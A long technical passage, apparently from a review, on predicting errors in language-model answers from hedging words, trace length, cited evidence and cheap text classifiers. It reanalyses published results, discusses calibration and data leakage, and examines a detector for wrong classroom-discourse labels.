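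The raters first marked many of the requests for clarification as wrong answers. The researchers noticed this before their analysis and relabelled 247 replies as abstentions. A reply such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" contains words of doubt, so counting such replies as errors could have made hedging look like a better detector than it was.

The published percentages imply the following counts:

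| | Wrong | Right | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 200 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 969 | 40.2% |
| All answers | 518 | 651 | 1,169 | 44.3% |

A hedged answer was much more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. A reviewer who checked the 200 hedged answers would find 128 errors, compared with about 89 in a random 200. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, and the AUROC of the three-level rating was only 0.56. After the reviewer checked the hedged 17%, the error rate among the rest would still be 40.2%, only four percentage points below the overall rate.

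Any such rule is limited because hedges are rare. Even if all 200 hedged answers had been wrong, 318 errors would remain among the other 969 answers, an error rate of 33%. A team that needs a low error rate among accepted answers would need a way to separate correct unhedged answers from wrong ones.

Hedges were particularly unhelpful when the question was incomplete. By the same arithmetic, hedged answers were wrong about 64% of the time whether or not the question was complete. Unhedged answers were wrong about 35% of the time on complete questions and about 49% on incomplete ones. The missing information made answers less reliable, but only 27 of 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions included a stated assumption or a note that something was missing.

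The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super, so a team needs to measure this share for its own model. The researchers asked for concise answers and kept the models' reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Asking for reasons might have produced more hedges.

### Words of doubt in long traces

Long traces usually contain at least a few hedges, so researchers look at how often hedges appear or at particular words. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two early reasoning models whose full traces they could read. The models answered 4,428 problems from Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark covering many subjects. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 72.5% of the Omni-MATH problems and 8.6% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions, and Claude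 was right on 69.1% and 9.2%.

Traces with a higher share of hedged sentences were correct less often. On Omni-MATH, the correlation between hedging rate and correctness was −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was −0.10 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.04 for Claude, and the Claude result was not statistically significant.

These correlations understate how informative hedging is on the harder benchmark, because a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome shrinks when one outcome is rare. If hedging rates followed bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, the correlations would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.65 and 0.59 on Omni-MATH and 0.60 and 0.54 on Humanity's Last Exam. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that hedging was a weak signal on both benchmarks and that the gap between them is smaller than the correlations imply.

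Trace length predicted correctness only on Omni-MATH, where accuracy fell by 6.2 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and by 3 for Claude with every additional 1,000 words. The researchers saw no pattern on Humanity's Last Exam, and they conclude that length predicts correctness only on benchmarks of intermediate difficulty. Low accuracy could also have hidden an effect. When only 9% of answers are right, halving the chance of success lowers accuracy by less than five points, and so few right answers make the change hard to measure.

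The emotional tone of the traces, as rated by OpenAI's o3-mini, showed a similar split. Accuracy on Omni-MATH was highest when the tone stayed steady or became slightly more positive, while accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam was low regardless of tone.

To find other words that go with errors, the researchers compared the accuracy of traces containing each common word with overall accuracy. Averaged over the two models and two benchmarks, traces with "complexity" were 0.59 times as likely to be right as traces in general. The ratio was 0.67 for "guess", 0.70 for "stuck" and 0.72 for "hard". Only "so" went with higher accuracy in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and the researchers attributed that to chance. Words of doubt therefore predicted errors better than any word predicted correct answers.

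The researchers used this search to pick the 25 words most strongly and consistently associated with errors, which they call "harmful". Only four of them, "likely", "probably", "possibly" and "often", are also on their list of hedges. The others include "missing", "information", "positions", "constraints", "combination" and "four". A small neural network that used only these words had a Matthews correlation of 0.354 on Omni-MATH and 0.229 on Humanity's Last Exam. When the researchers trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other, it scored 0.239 in one direction and 0.263 in the other. Adding the hedging rate and tone did not significantly help, and adding length made the results worse.

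A simpler rule flags an answer if any of the top five words appears in its trace. It had a Matthews correlation of 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on Humanity's Last Exam, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each test. The lower part of the table shows how the rule would perform at the benchmarks' actual error rates, averaged over the two models.

| Five-word rule | Omni-MATH | Humanity's Last Exam |
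|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 61% | 66% |
| Right answers flagged | 31% | 44% |
| Matthews correlation in the balanced test | 0.305 | 0.215 |
| Actual error rate | 29% | 91% |
| Matthews correlation at that rate | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| All answers flagged | 40% | 64% |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 19% | 86% |

On Omni-MATH, the rule could be useful to a team that can check 40% of the answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, the team would have to check almost two-thirds of the answers, and most of the ones it accepted unchecked would still be wrong.

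The researchers compared the rule with the confidence, from 0% to 100%, that the models stated for each answer. This baseline scored 0.065 on Omni-MATH and 0.085 on Humanity's Last Exam, but it used the stated confidence poorly. It flagged answers at random, with odds set by the confidence stated for each one. The models were so confident that it flagged only 55 of 1,034 test answers on Omni-MATH and one of 140 on Humanity's Last Exam. This shows that the percentages were much too high, but leaves open whether the less confident answers were wrong more often. A rule that flagged the least confident fifth might have done better.

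The figures for the words may also be too favourable. The researchers held back a fifth of the answers to test the neural network, but they describe no separate data for choosing the words, so the test answers appear to have influenced the choice. Testing on the other benchmark does not solve this, because a word was chosen only if it was associated with errors on both benchmarks.

This probably matters more on Humanity's Last Exam. On Omni-MATH, the ratio for "stuck" in DeepSeek-R1's traces was 0.51, with a margin of error of 0.06, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The margins on Humanity's Last Exam were several times wider. Claude's ratios for "stuck" and "hard" there were statistically compatible with no effect, and its ratio for "guess" was only narrowly distinguishable from no effect. Choosing the words using some questions and testing them on others would show how much of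 the result holds up.

Another weakness is that some of the words may indicate a problem's topic rather than doubt. "Positions", "constraints" and "combination" are common in counting and arrangement problems, which belong to discrete mathematics, the weakest area of Omni-MATH for both models. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 58% of discrete mathematics problems and Claude on 55%, about 0.80 times their overall accuracy. A word that appeared only in discrete mathematics would therefore have a ratio of about 0.80 even if it had nothing to do with doubt. The ratios for "position" were 0.80 and 0.79.

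Topic is a less convincing explanation for DeepSeek-R1's ratio of 0.42 for "guess". Claude's ratio was 0.80, which a topic word could also produce. A topic word can still help a detector on the benchmark it came from. But the question already reveals the topic, so a fair test would compare the 25 words with a classifier that reads only the question.

The words may also partly measure the length of the trace. The researchers' full list of words that consistently go with errors has more than 100 entries, including "an", "be" and "on", which don't express doubt. These words are probably on the list because a short trace has fewer chances to contain any given word, and short traces on Omni-MATH were more often right. This could also be why adding length did not help the neural network, since the words may already have supplied much of the same information.

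### What hedging adds beyond length

Althoubi tested how much a hedge count depends on the length of the trace. In Qwen3-8B's traces on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, a count of words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" had an AUROC of 0.807. After Althoubi removed the part of the count that length predicts, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Althoubi also fitted a statistical model that combined hedging with five other signals, including length and agreement between repeated samples. The weight for hedging was close to zero for seven of the eight language models tested. For the other, Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, it was about a seventh of the weight for agreement.

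The residualized result for Gemma-3-12B, which does not write a long trace, needs more caution. Adjusting for length lowered the AUROC of its hedge count from 0.467 to 0.148. This drop is more likely to come from the many answers with no hedges than from hedging being a strong sign of a right answer at any given length. Suppose two answers have no hedges, and their lengths predict 0.1 and 0.4 hedges. Their residuals are −0.1 and −0.4, so the longer answer looks less hedged, although neither has any hedges. Since longer answers were more often wrong, the residual will seem to link hedging with right answers. When most counts are zero, comparing answers of similar length is safer.

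Other researchers divide the number of hedges by the amount of text. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that correct responses were shorter and had a lower density of hedges and "thinking" markers, so length alone does not explain the extra hedges in wrong responses. However, density can itself depend on length if models hedge more often as a response goes on. In Althoubi's data, density had an AUROC of 0.611 for Qwen3-8B, even though the residualized count had no predictive value.

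Lee and colleagues sorted 960 traces from a small Nvidia reasoning model on AIME competition problems into five groups by length, then compared right and wrong traces of similar length. They report more "unproductive self-reflection" in the wrong traces, a behaviour they describe as including hedging. But hedging itself was equally common in right and wrong traces, at about 0.5 markers per 100 words.

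Recomputation, measured by counting the numbers that a trace derived at least three times, did differ between right and wrong traces. In the shortest group, wrong traces had 14.6 such numbers per 100 words, compared with 4.9 for right traces. Wrong traces also had more in every other length group except the longest. Phrases such as "which is impossible" showed a smaller difference. The comparison did not hold the problem fixed, so some of the gap may exist because problems that involve more arithmetic are also harder. Still, counting repeated calculations looks more promising on this task than searching for hesitant words.

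*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* provides the clearest evidence that hedging can add information about whether an answer is wrong. At equal length and on the same H-ARC grid puzzle, wrong traces had 0.43 more markers such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm" per 1,000 characters than correct ones (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.69). That is about nine extra markers in a trace of 20,000 characters.

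On Cortes, a set of questions about relations between things, the same analysis found no statistically significant difference. The estimate was larger than on H-ARC, at 0.82 extra markers per 1,000 characters in wrong traces, but the interval ran from 0.82 fewer to 2.45 more. Each model made only five to eight errors on Cortes, while the models made 1,390 errors between them on H-ARC. The results are weak evidence that hedging signals errors on H-ARC but not on Cortes, since the difference could be due entirely to the small number of errors on Cortes.

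Sample size is a less likely reason for the difference between the grid puzzles and competition mathematics, since Lee and colleagues found no gap in hundreds of mathematics traces. Word choice is also an unlikely reason, since both analyses counted "wait", "hmm", "actually" and "let me reconsider". Only the H-ARC analysis held the question fixed, but that doesn't explain the difference either. Variation in question difficulty would normally make hedging look more informative, yet hedging showed no effect in the mathematics data, where difficulty varied.

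The tasks may explain the difference. In competition mathematics, a model can often test a result by substituting it back into the problem or deriving it another way. "Wait" may then introduce a useful check, and correct traces will contain many such checks. In a grid puzzle, the model has to find a rule that fits a few examples. Until it finds one, it has little to confirm and may keep proposing rules and expressing doubt about them, so words of doubt would build up in failed attempts.

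The existing data cannot settle this, partly because the H-ARC data contain only one attempt per model on each puzzle. A better test would sample the same models many times on both kinds of task, count the same words, and compare right and wrong attempts at the same question. A team building a detector can check whether adding a hedging rate to the token count finds more errors in new answers from its own task.

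## Which evidence the explanation cites

Cue selection is the choice of which evidence from the input an explanation cites. Two explanations can be equally long and equally free of hedges but rely on different evidence. Suppose a model labels a news item "Business". "It reports a quarterly profit" is a good reason if the item does report one. "It describes a new browser" points towards technology instead, and "its overall theme fits the category" would suit any label.

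A detector can check whether the cited evidence appears in the input, whether it favours the chosen answer or another one, and whether it would fit other inputs just as well. These checks usually take more work than counting hedges, because they compare the explanation with the input or with the other possible answers.

### Is the evidence in the input?

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) was an early test of whether the evidence a model cites is in its input. It tested four language models of the GPT-3 era. The paper calls an explanation factual if the input supports it and consistent if the answer follows from it. One question asked how many chapters a manga artist's best-known series has. The passage about that series gives the number as 24, but the model's explanation gave 64, which appears in a decoy passage about a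 different title. The model then answered "64", so its explanation was consistent but not factual.

For one of the models, InstructGPT, Ye and Durrett report how often the answers were right, how often the explanations were factual, and how often the two matched. Their percentages imply the following counts, with 250 questions in each row.

| Task and order | Wrong answers | Unsupported explanations | Wrong answers among them | Share of errors found |
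|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic questions, answer first | 113 | 121 | 104 | 92% |
| Synthetic questions, explanation first | 104 | 68 | 44 | 42% |
| Questions with decoy passages, answer first | 115 | 77 | 68 | 59% |
| Questions with decoy passages, explanation first | 95 | 51 | 48 | 51% |

In the last row, 94% of the unsupported explanations came with wrong answers, compared with 38% of all explanations. Few text signals are that precise. But the researchers judged the explanations for the decoy questions by hand, so these figures show what a careful reader of the passages could achieve.

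Presence was less informative on the synthetic questions when the explanation came first. Only 65% of those explanations were consistent with the answer that followed, compared with 95% when the answer came first. The model often cited real facts and then drew the wrong conclusion from them, which a presence check cannot detect.

On the synthetic questions, a program could check the explanations, because each one consisted of two facts that should match sentences in the input exactly. Ye and Durrett went through the model's five most likely answers and took the first one with a factual explanation. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

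Ordinary text rarely matches word for word, so for the decoy questions they measured word overlap:

score of a sentence = the largest share of its words found in any one passage

An explanation gets the score of its lowest-scoring sentence. The score is a crude test of whether a claim is true. For example, the sentence "Seito Shokun has 64 chapters", about a manga series, scores 3 out of 5 because the passage about the series contains "Seito", "Shokun" and "chapters". The number 64 is wrong, but correcting it would raise the score only to 4 out of 5, and a harmless synonym elsewhere in the sentence could lower it again.

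Even so, overlap helped when Ye and Durrett combined it with the probability of the answer. With 64 labelled examples, accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage rose from 64.4% to 68.8%. On a third task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, adding overlap to the probabilities raised accuracy from 65.4% to 68.5% with 128 labelled examples but did not help with 32.

A newer method has a second model check each cited detail. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that answer questions about images. GPT-4o turns the details in each explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the shadows suggest midday, and answers them by looking at the image. The share of "yes" answers is the explanation's visual fidelity. Across three models and three datasets, average fidelity was higher for right answers than for wrong ones in all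 nine combinations, by 0.024 to 0.240 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was statistically significant in seven.

### Does the evidence favour the chosen answer?

Evidence can be present without supporting the answer. When asked the time of day, one model in the image study answered "noon" and cited a clock on a building, but the explanation didn't include the time shown on the clock. The correct answer was "afternoon".

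To measure direction, He and colleagues removed every mention of the possible answers from the explanation. A separate model then estimated how strongly the remaining text implied each answer:

contrastiveness = P(text implies the chosen answer) ÷ sum of P(text implies answer a) over all possible answers a

In the clock example, the probabilities were 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and 0.01 for morning, which gives a contrastiveness of 0.57. The explanation supported "afternoon" nearly as well as "noon".

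On A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice dataset, average contrastiveness was 0.24 to 0.28 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. On VizWiz, which contains questions that blind and low-vision people asked about their own photographs, the difference ranged from −0.10 to 0.05 and was never statistically significant. VizWiz has no fixed answer options, so a language model supplied the alternative answers. The measure may work poorly when these are not answers the model being checked might plausibly have given.

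When a task has a small set of labels, particular words in the explanation can indicate whether the model chose the right one. Ahtisham and colleagues trained a separate detector for each classroom label and listed the words that distinguished correct uses of that label from incorrect ones.

| Label | Words in explanations of right labels | Words in explanations of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Restating | verbatim, repeats, exactly | clarify, rephrase, confirm |
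| Revoicing | paraphrases, repeats, wording | question, check, understanding |
| Pressing for reasoning | justify, because, explain why | share, thinking, thoughts |
| Pressing for accuracy | precise, specific, term | check, confirm, correctness |
| Keeping everyone together | class, shared, orienting | agreement, explain, question |
| Getting students to relate | classmate, peer, react | connect, link, interaction |

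Restating means repeating a student's words, while revoicing means putting them differently. An explanation that uses "rephrase" to justify the label "restating" is therefore describing revoicing. One such explanation described a teacher who repeats part of an answer "for clarification, changing the words".

A single list for all labels would lose this information. The word "clarify" is associated with errors for the restating label, but it also appears in the study's example of a correct explanation for revoicing. Separate lists seem to help most with the harder labels. For the label about getting students to relate to each other's ideas, the specialist detector had an F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.15 for the general one.

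These words are still only indirect evidence. A model may write "verbatim" because the word fits the definition of restating, even when the teacher changed the student's words. For this label, using a program to compare the two utterances directly would be a better check than searching for "verbatim".

### Support and contradiction coverage

Writing a word list for every label takes time, but a simple classifier can produce the lists automatically. *Framework for Machine Evaluation of Reasoning Completeness in Large Language Models* (Patil, 2025) used logistic regression for this. The classifier gives each word a weight for each label. It then adds up the weights of the words in a text, counting a word more if it is frequent in that text and rare in others. A word with a positive weight supports the label, and a word with a negative weight contradicts it.

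For each text, Patil took the five words or two-word phrases with the most influence on a reference label and divided them into a supporting set and a contradicting set. The coverage of a set T is the share of it that the explanation mentions:

coverage(T) = (1 ÷ |T|) × Σ m(f), summed over every feature f in T

Here |T| is the number of features in the set, and m(f) is 1 if the explanation mentions f and 0 if it does not.

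For simplicity, this invented news item has five supporting words and five contradicting words: "Shares in a software maker rose after it reported higher quarterly profit. Investors welcomed sales of its new browser, which users can download from the internet." If the reference label is "Business", the supporting words are "shares", "quarterly", "profit", "investors" and "sales", and the contradicting words are "software", "browser", "users", "download" and "internet".

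| Label and explanation | Supporting coverage | Contradicting coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Business: "A software maker's quarterly profit pleased investors and lifted its shares." | 4/5 = 0.8 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Sci/Tech: "Users can download a new browser from the internet, and sales are strong." | 1/5 = 0.2 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

If "Business" is correct, the explanation for the wrong label contains more contradicting words. Patil looked for this pattern in DeepSeek-R1's explanations on four datasets: AG News (news topics), WikiOntology (types of things described in encyclopedia entries), IMDB (positive and negative film reviews) and GoEmotions (28 emotion labels). The table shows average coverage when different forms of the same word count as a match.

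| Dataset | Supporting, right labels | Supporting, wrong labels | Contradicting, right labels | Contradicting, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.534 | 0.472 | 0.154 | 0.247 |
| WikiOntology | 0.515 | 0.302 | 0.120 | 0.211 |
| IMDB | 0.227 | 0.196 | 0.156 | 0.172 |
| GoEmotions | 0.282 | 0.266 | 0.251 | 0.249 |

On the two topic datasets, explanations of wrong labels mentioned fewer supporting words and more contradicting ones. Length alone could not explain both results, because a longer explanation would tend to mention more words of both kinds. The differences were small on IMDB and not statistically significant on GoEmotions. Patil suggests that sentiment is spread over many words and that emotion labels overlap, so five features capture little of the evidence.

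The matching rule also affects the results. On IMDB, the difference in supporting coverage was 0.03 with the rule used in the table and 0.12 when a word had to match exactly. No version distinguishes relying on a word from dismissing it. "Although the item mentions a browser, it is mainly about profit" is a sensible explanation for "Business", but "browser" still raises its contradicting coverage.

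### Coverage or disagreement with the classifier?

Patil's main results are group averages with no AUROC, so they don't show how well coverage distinguishes individual wrong labels from right ones. Suppose each AG News item had just one contradicting word. Explanations would then mention it for 24.7% of wrong labels and 15.4% of right ones, for an AUROC of 0.55. If 10% of labels were wrong, 15% of the explanations that mentioned the word would accompany a wrong label. If each item had five contradicting words, and explanations mentioned each one independently at the same average rates, the AUROC would be 0.64. The actual AUROC depends on how coverage varies between explanations.

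A bigger problem is that Patil's paper describes the reference label at different points as the label DeepSeek-R1 predicted, the label the classifier predicted and the true label. The meaning of the score depends on which label was used.

| Reference label | What high contradicting coverage means | Can a team compute it for new items? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's | The explanation cites words that the classifier counts against DeepSeek-R1's own label | Yes |
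| The classifier's | The explanation cites words that count against the classifier's label, perhaps because DeepSeek-R1 chose another | Yes |
| The true one | The explanation cites words that count against the right answer | No |

In the news example, the Sci/Tech explanation has a contradicting coverage of 0.8 when the reference label is "Business". If the reference is the model's own label, "Sci/Tech", most of the words change from contradicting to supporting. Contradicting coverage falls to about 0.2, and the same explanation looks well supported. If the reference is the true label, the score uses the answer that the detector is supposed to help find, so the score cannot work on new items.

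If the reference is the classifier's label, coverage may mostly show that the classifier and DeepSeek-R1 disagree. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 labels 1,000 items and gets 100 wrong. The classifier chooses a different label for 60 of those 100 items and for 70 of the other 900. Suppose explanations mention 35% of the contradicting words when the two labels differ and 10% when they match, whether or not DeepSeek-R1 is right. Average contradicting coverage will then be 0.25 for wrong labels and 0.12 for right ones, a slightly larger difference than on AG News, but the explanations add no information about errors beyond whether the two labels differ.

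The missing baseline is therefore to flag an item whenever the two labels differ. In this example, it would flag 130 items and find 60 of the 100 errors without using the explanations. It takes almost no extra work, because calculating coverage already requires training the classifier. A stronger version would use the probability that the classifier gives to DeepSeek-R1's label, which also distinguishes near-ties from clear disagreements.

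To test whether coverage adds anything, a team could compare coverage for right and wrong labels, separately for items where the two systems agree and items where they disagree. The items where they agree are especially important, because the baseline misses every error there. If coverage predicts errors among these items, the explanation provides information that the classifier's label does not.

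### Vague cues and cues that point both ways

Some cited evidence is present in the input but too generic to support any answer. In the classroom study, a correct explanation for "pressing for reasoning" quoted the teacher's question, "How do you know". An incorrect one for "keeping everyone together" said that the teacher asks a question to make sure all students are following, which could describe many questions in any lesson. One test is to pair an explanation with other inputs and see whether it fits them equally well.

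Models that try to identify machine-written text often give generic reasons. Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, asked six models to judge whether texts came from a person or a language model and to explain their answers. One model attributed a passage about quantum entanglement to a machine because it contained technical terms, although human experts use them too. In another case, a model invented its evidence, citing repetitive sentences in a passage about gravitational waves that had no excessive repetition.

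Three annotators judged a sample of the explanations. For the three models with detailed results, they rejected 33% to 38% of the explanations for right verdicts and 80% to 83% of those for wrong verdicts. This gap may overstate what a reviewer without the answer could detect. In at least part of the study, the annotators knew who or what had written each text, and someone who knows that a verdict is wrong is unlikely to accept the reasons for it.

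The types of fault are more informative. Invented cues accounted for 2% to 6% of the rejected explanations for right verdicts and 10% to 19% of those for wrong verdicts. Ambiguous cues, such as technical terms, accounted for 32% to 40% and 14% to 34%, respectively. Invented cues therefore seem to be a more distinctive sign of error than ambiguous cues, but they are too rare to reveal most errors.

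Models also interpret the same cue in opposite ways. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations from 15 models and examined 840 verdicts from six of them in detail. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 took the specific examples and coherent organisation of a text about medical malpractice as signs of a human author. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly attributed the same text to a machine, citing its predictable transitions and uniform tone. Cues that are reliable in one model's explanations could therefore be misleading in another's.

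The researchers also counted words that refer to different kinds of cue. GPT-4o mentioned structure or formatting in 91% of its explanations when it correctly identified a machine-written text, but in only 33% when it mistook one for human writing. Since all the correct answers in this comparison were "machine" and all the incorrect ones were "human", the difference may show only that GPT-4o associates regular structure with machines.

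In this sample, the verdict alone predicts errors well, because six-sevenths of the texts were machine-written. GPT-4o was wrong in 27 of its 42 "human" verdicts and in only 5 of its 98 "machine" verdicts. An error detector that looked for words about structure could appear to work only because those words indicate the verdict, which the user already has.

Word counts also don't distinguish a cue that is present from one that is missing. Words such as "specific", "detail" and "example" appeared in 92% of GPT-5.5's explanations for correct "machine" verdicts, but this doesn't show that GPT-5.5 treats detail as a sign of a machine. In the example that Yuan and colleagues print, it attributes a text to a machine partly because the text lacks "specific contextual details". A fairer test would compare explanations for correct and incorrect verdicts of the same kind, such as GPT-4o's 15 correct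 and 27 incorrect "human" verdicts, and record whether each cue is present or missing.

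## Fitting, testing and setting the cut-off of a cheap classifier

Length, hedges and cited evidence are mostly weak signals on their own, so a team that wants a usable detector usually combines them or fits a classifier to all the words in the explanations. The team marks a sample of outputs right or wrong, turns each explanation into numbers, sets some outputs aside for testing and fits the classifier on the rest. It then compares the classifier with simpler rules, chooses a cut-off, and rechecks the detector once it is in use. Fitting takes little computing, and most problems arise in the other steps.

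### Labelling outputs and turning text into numbers

The labelled sample should be random, because if reviewers mark only outputs that already look doubtful, the classifier will have few confident errors to learn from. The number of errors in the sample matters more than its total size. At a 10% error rate, 500 outputs contain about 50 errors, which may be enough to fit weights for a few features, such as length and hedging rate, but not for several thousand individual words.

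Labelling may add less work than it seems. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, point out that teams rarely deploy a model without first evaluating it on labelled data, which they can also use to train a classifier.

A common way to turn text into numbers is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It gives each word in a text a weight:

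weight = number of times the word appears in the text × ln(N ÷ n)

Here N is the number of texts in the training data, and n is the number that contain the word. If "teacher" appears in 990 of 1,000 explanations and "verbatim" in 20, one use of "teacher" has a weight of 0.01 and one use of "verbatim" has a weight of 3.9. Each explanation becomes a row of numbers, most of them zero, with one column per word.

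Software packages usually add small constants to this formula and rescale each row so that long and short texts have the same overall size. The rescaling removes much of the information about length, so a team should add the token count as a separate column.

TF-IDF ignores word order, so it treats "not verbatim" as one "not" and one "verbatim". This seems to have mattered little in the classroom study. Ahtisham and colleagues used 3,227 single words, and adding two- and three-word phrases raised F1 by less than 0.2%. They also removed stop words, which are very common words such as "the". Standard stop-word lists often include "not", "because" and "could", so a team should read its list first, or it may delete the hedges it wants to measure.

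### Fitting and calibrating

The simplest choice is logistic regression, which Patil used to find supporting and contradicting words. Its coefficients show which words raise the risk of an error. When there are many words, a penalty on large coefficients keeps the classifier from relying on words that matched errors in the training data by chance. A random forest averages many decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the training data. It can use combinations of words, such as "verbatim" and "not" in the same explanation. Logistic regression can do this only if someone adds a column for the pair.

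Mbacke and colleagues fitted both kinds of classifier to each task and kept whichever had the higher AUROC. The better kind varied from task to task. The features were existing confidence scores and whether the model had correctly answered the 20 most similar questions in a labelled reference set. They did not include the wording of explanations.

A more elaborate classifier can do worse. The same researchers tested APRICOT with its default settings. APRICOT is a neural network that reads the question and the answer. Its AUROC ranged from 0.41 to 0.54 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, while their method's ranged from 0.71 to 0.91. They acknowledge that tuning APRICOT for each task would probably have helped.

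The team should also check the classifier's calibration. Expected calibration error, a standard measure, sorts outputs into bins by predicted probability and finds the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of outputs that were right. It then averages these gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds by the same number, called the temperature, and leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. With a temperature of 2, a predicted 90% becomes 75%.

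This correction is simple enough to make a good baseline. Mbacke and colleagues applied it to the confidence that models stated in their own answers. For GPT-4.1 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, it cut the calibration error from 0.322 to 0.016, lower than the full classifier's 0.029. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it cut the error only from 0.325 to 0.183, while the classifier reached 0.040. The single temperature did at least as well as the classifier in six of the 12 combinations.

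Temperature scaling cannot undo the effect of class weighting, a common setting that makes rare errors count for more during fitting. If 10% of outputs are wrong, "balanced" weighting makes each error count as much as nine right answers. This multiplies the predicted odds of error by nine, so an output with a true risk of 10% gets a score of 50%. A 50% score has log-odds of zero, and dividing zero by any temperature leaves the score unchanged. Subtracting ln 9 from the log-odds corrects this, as does fitting both a slope and a constant to the log-odds on held-out labelled data.

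### Splitting the data

A classifier can memorise its training data, so only its performance on other outputs measures how well it flags errors. The most common mistake is leakage, where information about the test answers gets into the training data.

The classroom study was open to leakage because four models labelled the same utterances. Suppose GPT-5's explanation for the floating object example is in the training set and Gemini's is in the test set. The classifier could learn that explanations with "floating" and "volume" go with a wrong label, then score better on the test set by recognising the same utterance, which would not help it on a new lesson.

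The February 2026 version of Ahtisham and colleagues' paper describes a random split that kept the proportions of right and wrong labels the same in the training and test sets. Such a split can still put explanations from the same transcript in both sets. In the later conference version, they add that they kept each transcript entirely in one set. The results are identical in the two versions, so the February text may simply have left out this detail. The size of the test set supports that explanation. It has 6,110 of the 30,300 explanations, whereas an exact 20% would be 6,060, and whole transcripts rarely add up to exactly a fifth.

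A team should split its data by the largest unit that will be new when the detector is in use. For classroom labels, this might be the teacher, since one teacher's habits of speech could appear in several transcripts. The team should also choose its vocabulary, word weights and settings without using the test set. Using the test set to pick the best of several classifiers also inflates that classifier's score, although this probably made little difference in the classroom study, which compared only five classifiers on 6,110 explanations.

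Leakage can also come from a feature that will not exist for new outputs. In *Predicting LLM Correctness in Prosthodontics Using Metadata and Hallucination Signals*, Susanto, Pranawiyana and colleagues (2025) predicted which questions two models would get right on a dental exam. For one model, prediction accuracy rose from 79.6% to 89.8% when the predictor was also given data on whether each explanation contradicted a reference explanation or had certain other faults. The researchers present this only as an upper bound, because a new question usually has no reference explanation.

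### The classroom detector

Ahtisham and colleagues trained their classifiers on 24,190 explanations and tested them on the other 6,110. A random forest of 100 trees did best, with a precision of 0.807, a recall of 0.854, an F1 of 0.830 and an accuracy of 81.1%. The other four classifiers had F1 scores between 0.789 and 0.812, with logistic regression at 0.802.

These figures appear to treat right labels as the target class, since the outcome variable is called "IsCorrect". If so, they also show how many labels were wrong. If r is the share of labels that were right, the random forest accepts right labels amounting to 0.854r of all labels and misses 0.146r. Its precision of 0.807 means that it also accepts wrong labels amounting to 0.204r. Its mistakes therefore total 0.350r, which must equal 18.9% of all labels because its accuracy is 81.1%. This gives r = 0.54, so about 46% of the labels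 were wrong. The figures for the other four classifiers give the same result.

In the test set, the random forest flagged about 2,140 of 2,810 wrong labels, or 76%, and about 480 of 3,300 right ones, or 15%. The table shows the results if both rates stayed the same on a workload where only 10% of labels were wrong.

| | 46% of labels wrong | 10% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labels flagged | 43% | 21% |
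| Flagged labels that are wrong | 82% | 37% |
| Accepted labels that are wrong | 19% | 3% |
| F1 for right labels | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| F1 from accepting every label | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The detector would be useful on either workload, but F1 doesn't measure this well. At a 10% error rate, accepting every label would give a higher F1, even though the detector would cut the error rate among accepted labels from 10% to 3%.

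If the target class was wrong labels instead, 54% of labels were wrong, and the detector caught 85% of them while flagging 24% of the correct labels. At a 10% error rate, about 28% of its flags would then be correct, rather than 37%.

The detector also cannot catch errors where the model missed a teaching move, because the prompt asked for an explanation only when the model found one. *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?* (Vanacore and Kizilcec, 2025) tested the same four models, among others, on the same transcripts. With definitions but no examples in the prompt, the models' average recall was 0.59 to 0.66, so they missed many moves.

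#### Which words and which models

Ahtisham and colleagues also counted words from four categories in LIWC, a program that sorts words by psychological meaning. They report that explanations of wrong labels were five times more likely to contain hedges such as "might", and twice as likely to contain words such as "think" and "realize". Contrast words such as "but" and "however" were about equally common in explanations of right and wrong labels. A rule that flags hedges would still miss 95% of errors if only 5% of the explanations of wrong labels contained a hedge.

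Causal words such as "because" were more common in explanations of right labels (0.18 per 100 words) than in explanations of wrong ones (0.12). The researchers treat this difference as a main sign of correctness, but the explanations are so short that it is almost useless for sorting individual labels. At 20 words each, about one in 28 explanations of right labels would contain a causal word, compared with one in 42 for wrong labels. A detector based only on causal words would have an AUROC of about 0.51.

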